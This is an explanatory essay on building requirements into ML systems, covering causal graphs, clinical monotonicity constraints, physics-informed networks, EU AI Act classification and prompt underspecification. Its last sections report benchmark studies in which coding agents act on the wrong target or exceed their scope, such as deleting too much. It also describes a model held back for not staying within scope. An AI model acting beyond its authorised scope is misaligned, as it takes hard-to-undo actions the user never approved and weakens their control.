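They derived five requirements from the full graph. The training data must include motors that shake but cool properly, faults at different room temperatures, and realistic sensor noise. The predictor must accept measurements of temperature, magnetic field and vibration, and must not diagnose a cooling fault from vibration alone. The device needs a new sensor for room temperature. Without the graph, a team might have trained on data in which every shaking motor had a cooling fault, and a held-out test from the same data would not have revealed the problem.

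Engineers can also use the graph to check the system during operation. The graph implies that vibration and room temperature are independent, so a monitor can track their correlation and raise an alarm if it becomes too strong. If hot rooms started to damage fans, for example, the two would rise together. Engineers can see from this alarm which assumption to examine, which they couldn't learn from a general measure of how unusual an input is.

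Heyn and colleagues suggest another test, which is to trigger faults at different room temperatures and check that the device detects them equally often. This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the graph, which implies only that room temperature has no effect on the classification once the readings of the three sensors are fixed.

The monitor would detect some mistakes in a graph, but data cannot reveal all of them. "Warmth causes softness" and "softness causes warmth" both imply that the two go together, so a table recording the warmth and softness of pears fits either. A wrong graph can also lead engineers to hold fixed a variable that they should leave alone. Suppose a factory repairs every motor that shakes or runs hot, and the engineers use data only from repaired motors. Any motor in their data that doesn't shake must run hot, so shaking will seem to protect against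 heat even if the two are unrelated.

Heyn and colleagues call their work a vision, and they have not yet tested whether detectors built from such requirements are more robust.

### Constraints on the predictor

Developers can also restrict which predictors training is allowed to return. A *monotonicity* constraint requires the output never to move in the wrong direction. If survival should never improve as a tumour's stage rises, then

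$$f(x') \le f(x)$$

whenever *x*′ is the same patient as *x* with a higher stage. A *symmetry* constraint requires that *f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*) for every transformation *g* in some family. A slice of tissue under a microscope has no top or bottom, for instance, so turning the image should not change the diagnosis. Developers can guarantee this for quarter turns by averaging the predictor's outputs over all four positions of the image. The same trick would ruin a predictor for handwritten digits, because half a turn changes a 6 into a 9.

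Such constraints can determine the choice between predictors with equal scores on held-out data. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested monotonicity on the records of 85,432 Americans who received surgery or radiation for prostate cancer. The task was to predict from 23 features whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% were. The predictor was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

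They first sent a survey to five clinicians, asking how an increase in each feature would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. Where a majority agreed on a direction, the researchers discussed the feature further with their main clinical collaborator. They ended up with nine features that should never raise the chance of survival:

- age at diagnosis and a score for other illnesses;
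- four measures of the cancer's stage;
- the level of PSA, a protein in the blood that doctors use as a marker for the disease;
- two grades for how abnormal the cancer cells look.

Vallon and colleagues checked a trained predictor by setting one feature to the same value for all 17,087 test patients, averaging the predictions, and repeating this for every value of the feature. The average should fall or stay level as the value rises. In a predictor trained on 68,345 patients, the average rose and fell for the stage of the original tumour, the PSA level and one of the cell grades. This happened even at values that many patients had, so a lack of examples does not fully explain it. The researchers present these three violations as examples and do not report how many of the nine features violated the clinicians' expectations, or how often violations occurred across training runs.

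They then trained a predictor with all nine constraints. The violations disappeared, and the AUC was 0.77 with and without the constraints. To see whether this depended on the amount of data, they trained both versions on 300 random samples of each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. With 100 or 200 patients, the constrained version was more accurate. With more patients, the two versions did equally well but still gave individual patients different predictions.

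Vallon and colleagues tested whether the method was flexible enough to satisfy any constraint without losing accuracy. They reversed all nine constraints, so that older age and a later stage could only raise predicted survival, and accuracy was significantly worse at every sample size. The data were therefore enough to rule out the opposite of what the clinicians believed, but not enough to make the unconstrained predictor follow their beliefs at every step.

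It is less clear whether clinicians can recognise the better predictor. Six clinicians looked at charts for 216 patients. Each chart showed the five features that most influenced the predictions of the two versions. The clinicians preferred the constrained version 47.7% of the time, which is close to chance, but were more likely to choose it when the two explanations differed more. The researchers see this as a first sign that clinicians' preferences could guide training. The results are also a reason to ask clinicians directly what they expect, as the survey did, rather than rely on them to notice a violation in a chart.

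### When a constraint is false

Suppose the wholesaler believes that colder is always safer for pears and requires the predicted risk never to fall as the temperature rises. He has large and equal numbers of crates from four temperatures, but he has forgotten about frost:

| Temperature in the lorry | −3 °C | 1 °C | 5 °C | 9 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crates that spoil | 40% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
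| Best prediction without the constraint | 40% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Best prediction with the constraint | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 50% |

Under the constraint, the prediction cannot drop from 40% to 10%, so the model minimizes squared error by giving the three coldest groups their common average. At the costs given earlier, the wholesaler holds back any crate with a predicted risk above 1/6, so he now holds back the crates at 1 °C, his safest, and loses 0.4 units of money on each compared with delivering it. More records will not help, because the constraint rules out the right answer. With only a few crates at each temperature, the false constraint might still improve predictions by making the averages more stable, as the false straight-line boundary did in Domingos's experiment.

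A held-out test would expose the frost problem, since the constrained predictor has a larger error. But a loss of accuracy does not prove that a constraint is false. In the invented hospital, 5% of the pneumonia patients with asthma died and 10% of the others. A doctor might reasonably insist that asthma never lower the predicted risk. The best predictor that satisfies this constraint gives everyone a risk of 9.5%, which fits the records worse. The constraint is correct about the disease, but the records don't match it because they also reflect intensive care. It stops the hospital from ranking patients with asthma as safer, but 9.5% is still less than half of their true risk at home of 20%.

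When a constraint lowers accuracy, the constraint may be wrong, as with frost, or the data may be misleading, as with asthma. Developers cannot tell which from the held-out score, so they have to investigate the cause.

### A physical law in the loss

A constraint on direction says nothing about amounts. Where people know an equation, they can use more of their knowledge. A pear in a warm lorry, for example, warms towards the temperature of the air at a rate proportional to the difference:

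$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - T_{\text{air}}).$$

A *physics-informed neural network*, a method that Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis made popular in the late 2010s, learns a function *f*(*t*) for the temperature from a loss with two parts:

$$L(f) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(t_i) - T_i\big)^2}_{\text{data error}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(f'(s_j) + k\big(f(s_j) - T_{\text{air}}\big)\Big)^2}_{\text{equation error}}.$$

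The first part compares the function with *n* thermometer readings. The second measures how far the function departs from the law at *m* other times, and needs no readings. The weight λ sets how much the law counts. If pears at 2 °C enter a lorry at 20 °C and *k* is 0.1 per hour, the law and the single starting temperature determine the whole curve. The pears reach 8 °C after about four hours and 11 °C after about seven. Without the law, infinitely many curves would fit that one reading.

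Training can go wrong even if the law is right, because the loss measures the equation error only at the chosen times. A function could start at 2 °C, jump to 20 °C before the first of these times and stay there. It would have no data error, and no equation error either, because pears at the temperature of the air stop warming. Its total loss would be zero, but it would be wrong for the whole trip. Measuring the equation error at more times soon after the start makes such a jump harder.

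The weight λ is also difficult to choose. If it is too small, the law has little effect on the network, and if it is too large, the network may follow the law but fit the readings poorly. A suitable value also depends on the units. Measuring time in minutes instead of hours divides the equation error by 3,600, so λ has to be 3,600 times as large to have the same effect.

Finally, the equation can make the loss hard to minimise. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Aditi Krishnapriyan and colleagues, 2021) examined simple problems, such as a pattern moving at a constant speed. The networks learned slow movement well but failed at higher speeds. They were large enough to represent the right answer, but training did not find it. Starting with an easy version of the equation and gradually making it harder greatly reduced the error.

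The law may also be incomplete. Ripening pears give off heat, and if this alone would warm them by 0.3 °C an hour, they will settle at 23 °C in air at 20 °C. A network that follows the simple law closely will predict 20 °C. A hard constraint would prevent the readings from correcting this error. With a penalty and a moderate λ, enough readings can pull the prediction towards 23 °C, but the error goes uncorrected on the part of the trip without readings.

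### Naming the hidden variables

Ripeness at picking affects spoilage, but the wholesaler has no record of it. In a probabilistic model, he can include it anyway. With *r* for ripeness, *w* for warm hours and *y* for spoilage,

$$p(y \mid w) = \sum_r p(r)\,p(y \mid w, r),$$

if ripeness does not depend on the warm hours. Suppose the growers tell him that one batch in five is overripe, and that after a typical trip 70% of overripe crates spoil and 10% of firm ones. The risk for a crate from an unknown batch is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22%.

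The model becomes more useful once crates from the same batch arrive. If two of the first three have spoiled, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the batch is overripe from 20% to 80%, and the risk for the next crate to 58%. The wholesaler can also change one part of the model without collecting new data. If a grower starts picking earlier and only one batch in 20 is overripe, the risk for an unknown batch falls to 13%, so he can deliver those crates.

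A hidden variable can also represent the quantity of interest. The corner shops claimed refunds for only 60% of their spoiled pears, so a predictor trained on the claims gave 6 kg when the true figure was 10 kg. A model that includes both the true weight and how claims depend on it would divide the 6 kg by 0.6 to get 10 kg. Such a predictor contains a measurement model in the sense of Jacobs and Wallach.

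Naming a variable does not ensure that it stands for the right thing. If two of the first three crates from a batch spoiled because a cold store broke down, the calculation would still put the probability of an overripe batch at 80%, because the model does not account for cold-store breakdowns. The wholesaler might then complain to the wrong grower. The correction for unclaimed losses can also be wrong. If the shops claim for 80% of their losses, it turns 10 kg of spoiled pears into a prediction of 13.3 kg, and only weighing some pears would reveal the error.

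The data may not determine the numbers either. If the wholesaler sees only one crate from each batch, he can learn that the overall risk is 22%, but that figure would also fit if half the batches were overripe and 34% of their crates spoiled. He needs at least three crates from each batch to separate two kinds of batch by their spoilage alone, and even then someone has to say which kind is overripe.

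### What expert knowledge costs

Vallon and colleagues studied only one disease, partly because collecting reliable knowledge took engineers and clinicians so much time. Their survey questions were fairly simple, asking for one direction for each feature. A causal graph takes more work because any two variables may be connected, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten variables to 435 with thirty. The researchers suggest building a shared library of accepted clinical relations so that later projects need not collect them again.

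Experts also disagree. A majority of five clinicians may be only three, and a hard constraint does not show how close the vote was. When experts are divided, developers can leave the feature unconstrained, or train a predictor for each view and check whether any decision changes. Disagreement about graphs is harder to handle, and Heyn and colleagues say that engineers still need methods for choosing between competing graphs and for knowing when a graph contains enough information.

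Knowledge also goes out of date. The patients in the prostate study were diagnosed in 2004 and 2005. If a new treatment worked far better for a later stage than for an earlier one, survival might no longer fall with each later stage. An unconstrained predictor could learn this from new records, but a constrained one would keep the old assumption through every retraining until somebody removed it. The pedestrian vocabulary came partly from books published between 1500 and 2019, which are a poor source for recent things such as electric scooters. Barzamini and colleagues suggest repeating the search from time to time and replacing old entries.

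If Sutton's argument is right, the benefits should shrink as data accumulate. In the prostate study, the gain in accuracy disappeared above 200 patients, but the constraints still removed the violations with 68,345 patients. Whether they were worth the effort therefore depends on whether the required behaviour matters in itself.

### Drafts from language models

Language models can now write a first draft of a domain model in seconds, which could save experts time. The format is the easiest part of a draft to check. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) reviews an early study in which ChatGPT's class diagrams mostly followed the rules of the notation but often had the wrong meaning. *DTScribe* (2026) uses an automatic reasoner to find where a draft breaks the rules of a given vocabulary, then has the language model repair the errors over several rounds. This removes formal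 errors, but a statement can follow every rule and still be false. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), another review, finds that checks on meaning mostly depend on expert judgement.

Comparing drafts with models that experts have already written is one way to reuse that judgement. *Towards Standardized Evaluation in Automated Domain Modeling* provides 53 such models with matching descriptions in plain language. *Comparing Domain-Model Similarity Metrics Against Human Expert Ratings* (2026) describes a grading scheme that labels each element of a draft as an exact match, an equivalent match, a partial match or no match. An element with no match may be a mistake or something the expert forgot.

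*UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-4, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 with software engineers. A common weakness of the language models was *implicit* classes, which the written requirements do not mention and engineers infer from business rules or domain knowledge. A domain model is supposed to supply this unstated knowledge. The three language models are no longer recent, and newer ones may do better.

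Experts can also review a draft directly. In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026), GPT-4o proposed relations between scientific concepts, and reviewers accepted 344 of 429, or 80%. They accepted 85% of the relations between concepts from the same field and 75% of those between concepts from different fields. According to the paper, a justification can sound scientifically plausible even when the relation is wrong. If each relation had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a draft with ten relations would be entirely right only 11% of the time. The study could not measure how many relations GPT-4o missed, because there was no complete list to compare against.

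*The AnIML Ontology* (2026) keeps drafting and approval separate. A language model read long technical documents about laboratory data and drafted questions that the finished domain model should answer. Four experts from Unilever accepted, rejected or commented on each question, and their comments went into the next round of drafting. After three rounds they had approved 102 questions. Two experts rejected "What result blueprints are defined for a technique?" because it was ambiguous. *IDEA2* (2026), which describes the workflow in more detail, explains that engineers know how to write such questions but lack the scientific knowledge, while scientists often struggle to put their knowledge in the required form.

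This arrangement saves experts from starting from scratch, but they can only comment on what they are shown. A language model that read the wholesaler's files could probably suggest ripeness, variety and hot weather, which books on fruit discuss. It would be much less likely to suggest that one driver packs ice around the crates on warm days, because nobody has written that down and the wholesaler would have to ask the driver.

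## General-purpose models and incomplete instructions

The wholesaler could also skip the domain model and tell a language model what he wants: "Warn the shops about any pears that may arrive spoiled tomorrow." A current model can read his delivery records, choose a rule and write the emails, even though he hasn't labelled any crates or trained a model.

Developers train such *general-purpose* models on text about nearly every subject, and then train them to follow instructions, without choosing a problem domain. The user supplies the specification when using the model, in a *prompt* written mostly in ordinary language. The wholesaler's prompt doesn't state how likely spoilage must be before a shop gets a warning, or whether the model should send the emails or only draft them. The model fills these gaps with whatever its training has made likely, so part of *S* in the condition *D*, *S* ⊨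 *R* is unwritten.

The wholesaler also has no held-out test for his prompt. He will probably read a few of the emails and decide whether they look right.

### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its *intended purpose*. The law firm Freshfields quotes the Act's definition of this as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use that the provider gives in instructions, sales material and technical documents. An intended purpose therefore resembles an operational design domain, but also includes a goal.

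General-purpose models have no intended purpose of their own. The Act defines them partly by their ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in *General-purpose AI models*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur). CEE Legal Matters points out that the concept of intended purpose comes from product safety law and does not fit general-purpose systems well.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to fill the gap. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Gowling WLG, another law firm, says that providers of general-purpose systems must also describe the potential uses. The guidelines are not binding. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for standalone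 systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products.

Responsibility can also move to the user. Anyone who repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use legally becomes its provider, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. If the wholesaler used a chatbot to rank applicants for a driving job, he would take on the provider's duties for a model he did not train. The person who chooses the purpose may know little about how the model behaves when instructions are incomplete.

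### Requirements left out of a prompt

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to requirements that a developer does not state. Their three tasks were explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they assembled 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, brainstorming by a language model and an analysis of faulty answers. For example, a travel adviser should mention visa rules and warn about bad weather.

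Each prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. They used automatic checkers, mostly language models, to test whether each answer met each requirement. In a sample, the checkers' results matched a human judge's 95.6% of the time.

The first experiment used Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old models. Answers met a requirement about 23 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements, such as starting with a summary (70.7%), and much worse on *conditional* requirements, which apply only to some inputs (22.9%). A weather warning is conditional, since many trips don't need one.

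Developers are also likely to miss conditional requirements, because they usually add an instruction after noticing a bad answer. Suppose a requirement applies to a share *a* of inputs, the model violates it in a share *b* of those, and the developer notices a share *c* of the violations. As with rare failures in random testing, she must read about 3/(*abc*) answers to have a 95% chance of discovering the requirement. If *a* is 20%, *b* is 50% and she notices every violation, she must read about 30 answers. If *a* is 2%, *b* is 10% and *c* is 50%, she must read about 3,000. She may have to start again after each change to the prompt or the model.

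Whether an answer met an unstated requirement also depended on which other requirements the prompt contained. The standard deviation between prompts was 8.9 points, more than twice that for stated requirements. Part of the variation for stated requirements came from conflicts between them. Without the conflicting requirements, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for unstated ones.

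Yang and colleagues also compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. When a newer version replaced an older one, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points, almost twice the share for stated requirements. One update to GPT-4o made its answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim. If a prompt leaves out ten requirements and each has an independent 5.9% chance of such a fall, an update has a 46% chance of causing at least one, even if the developer changes nothing.

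### Why a longer prompt did not solve it

Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them, which limits how much it helps to state everything. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. If the failures were independent, even an average of 85% would mean that at most 5% of answers met all 19 requirements.

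In 11.4% of pairs of requirements, stating one lowered performance on the other by more than 5 points. For example, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow made the models less likely to describe the code's error handling. Performance on other requirements fell without an obvious conflict, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

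They then used a program to find the best subset of requirements to state in the prompt, leaving out those that Llama 3.3 met without being told to. This improved average performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Another program, which rewrote and reorganised the prompts, improved performance by 5.8%. Both programs scored every answer against all the requirements, including the unstated ones. A developer can therefore safely leave a requirement out of the prompt only if she has recorded it elsewhere and keeps testing for it.

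The prompts were artificial and no working developers took part. The researchers report similar results for two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, and for a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Current models may follow long prompts better, but the study includes no figures for them.

### Long tasks with missing information

A travel adviser's answer is only text, and the traveller can ask again. An *agent*, a language model that acts through tools such as file systems and databases, may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested what agents do when a long task lacks information. They started with complete tasks from three existing benchmarks and had a language model delete one or two pieces of information of these kinds:

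| Missing information | Example of the resulting question |
|---|---|
| Goal | What should the agent calculate from the attendance and salary files? |
| Constraint | Does "top customers" mean by revenue or by number of orders? |
| Input | Which dataset is "the latest"? |
| Context | Which team should receive the report? |

Agents then tried each altered task several times. Pu and colleagues called a task *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if the results varied, and *benign* if every attempt succeeded. They discarded altered tasks that still made sense but had become different requests. The final set has 285 tasks, 100 of them from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use.

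In a second round, the agents could put questions to a simulated user, a language model that knew the deleted information and answered only questions about it. For MCP-Atlas, the table gives the share of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, and how often each agent asked a question when it could:

| Model | Complete task | Information missing | Missing, but able to ask | Runs with a question |
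|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% or 77% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

(Pu and colleagues report both figures for Gemini 3 Pro.)

The fall in the third column does not show how often missing information matters in ordinary work, because the researchers chose outcome-critical tasks for half of the set. They had also chosen original tasks that three of the models could complete. The recovery is more informative, because asking questions helped every model but none matched its score on the complete tasks, even though the user knew the answers. Allowing three attempts also makes the agents look more reliable than they would be in real use, where a user may have only one.

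Agents asked questions far less often in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of code repairs. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs, with no gain in success. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. It gained less on office tasks from TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 87% of runs but its success rate rose only from 34% to 40%.

Vague wording could do more harm than a missing detail. In a separate test on the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 29.6% of cases when the researchers deleted a detail, and in 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase, such as "a specific shade of blue" for an exact colour code. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording encourages confident but wrong assumptions, while an agent may notice that a detail is missing and ask for it.

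How often an agent should ask questions depends on how disruptive an interruption would be. When the prompt described the user as waiting to answer questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 in 300 runs, and being able to ask raised its average progress by 26 points. When the prompt described the user as a busy executive, the agent asked 124, and the gain was 17 points. A user can therefore influence how often the agent asks with one sentence, but has to add that sentence to the specification.

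### Wrong targets and excess scope

An agent that lacks information may also complete the wrong task. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents UnderspecBench, a benchmark of 69 kinds of operations work, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a software release. Each is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

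For every kind of task, the researchers varied the instruction in three ways. The wording of the intent had four levels, from a clear statement of the action to a vague hint. The wording of the target also had four, from an exact name to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects. Possible damage had two levels, a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread and are hard to undo. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 prompts for each kind of task, or 2,208 in all. The computer environment and the correct action stayed the same, so differences in behaviour came from the wording.

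The agents worked in isolated test environments without asking for approval before each action. A program compared the environment before and after the agent acted. It recorded a *wrong target* if the agent acted on an object other than the intended one, and *excess scope* if the agent did more than the task needed, such as running a command that deleted too much. It recorded a *safe success* if the agent did what was intended and nothing else.

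| Agent software and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope | Either violation | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
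| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

These are shares of all runs. Of the runs in which an agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% included a violation.

DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes, so a test that counted only completed tasks would favour it. It also had the most violations. When it acted, it did so safely 44% of the time, about the same as Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, but it acted in 83% of runs, compared with 48% for Haiku. The surrounding software mattered too, since Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode.

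Performance suffered most when the target was unclear. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe successes fell from 67.9% with an exact target to 8.6% with the vaguest, and actions on the wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Unclear intent had a weaker effect, because an agent can often work out what to do with an object once it knows which one the user means. The possible damage barely affected how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones.

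Even when the user named an exact target, 31.4% of runs that included an action had excess scope, so naming the object does not fully solve the problem. Excess scope was most common in work on shared controls, such as traffic routing and alerts, where a change can affect much more than the object the user mentioned.

Ji and colleagues tested small models rather than the strongest ones, and they switched off the human approval that many companies require. Their program accepts only one action per task as correct, so it may penalise a reasonable alternative. The figures are a poor estimate of how often agents cause accidents at work, but they are good evidence that an agent's willingness to act is a weak sign that it has understood the instruction.

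### Whether more capable models remove the problem

The problem may well shrink as models improve. In the study by Yang and colleagues, o3-mini met about a fifth more of the unstated requirements than Llama 3.3 did. Many gaps concern common knowledge or common preferences, which a better model can learn from other people's text. In MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 92% of the few tasks that lacked context, compared with 37% of those that lacked a constraint.

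Training can also teach models to ask for clarification. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models given only prompts either asked a question every time or asked questions too vague to help. Rewarding useful questions during training improved both the timing and the content. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether an instruction needed clarification in 84% of cases. These results suggest that some of the failures in LHAW and UnderspecBench come from how the models were trained, and that developers can fix them by training the models differently.

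A person given the same task would have to guess too. Nobody gives a new employee a complete specification, and an assistant who asked about every detail would be useless. If a model guessed as well as an experienced colleague, demanding more might seem pedantic.

An agent cannot always infer the missing information. If two code branches both fit "the old one", even a more intelligent agent could not tell which one the user had in mind. It has to recognise the gap and ask, and the user has to know the answer. However, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks, performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, while the burden on users grew. Asking for approval is no substitute for asking good questions, since Claude Code users approve 93% of approval requests, according to an Anthropic figure that Ji and colleagues cite.

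A model that is better at finishing tasks can also be worse at staying within its authorised scope. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within scope. In the same article, OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness".

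The deeper problem is that even a correctly inferred requirement remains unstated, so a later version of the model may not meet it. Suppose the model has always drafted the wholesaler's emails without sending them. He may come to rely on this, but he never asked for it and has no test that would fail if it changed. The next version may send the emails because it is better at completing tasks. An experienced colleague also has unwritten habits, but they rarely change overnight, and her employer can ask her what she has been assuming.

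Better models therefore reduce how much people need to put in the prompt more than how much they need to write down and test. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a stable list of requirements, checking all of them whenever the model or the prompt changes, and deciding again which ones to include in the prompt. Developers can automate much of this, but someone still has to think of the requirements.

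For actions that are hard to undo, Ji and colleagues recommend limits that do not depend on the model's judgement, such as software that blocks a destructive command until a person confirms it. The wholesaler can let the model write drafts without giving it access to the program that sends them. If a draft doesn't match what he meant, he can then correct it in a few minutes.
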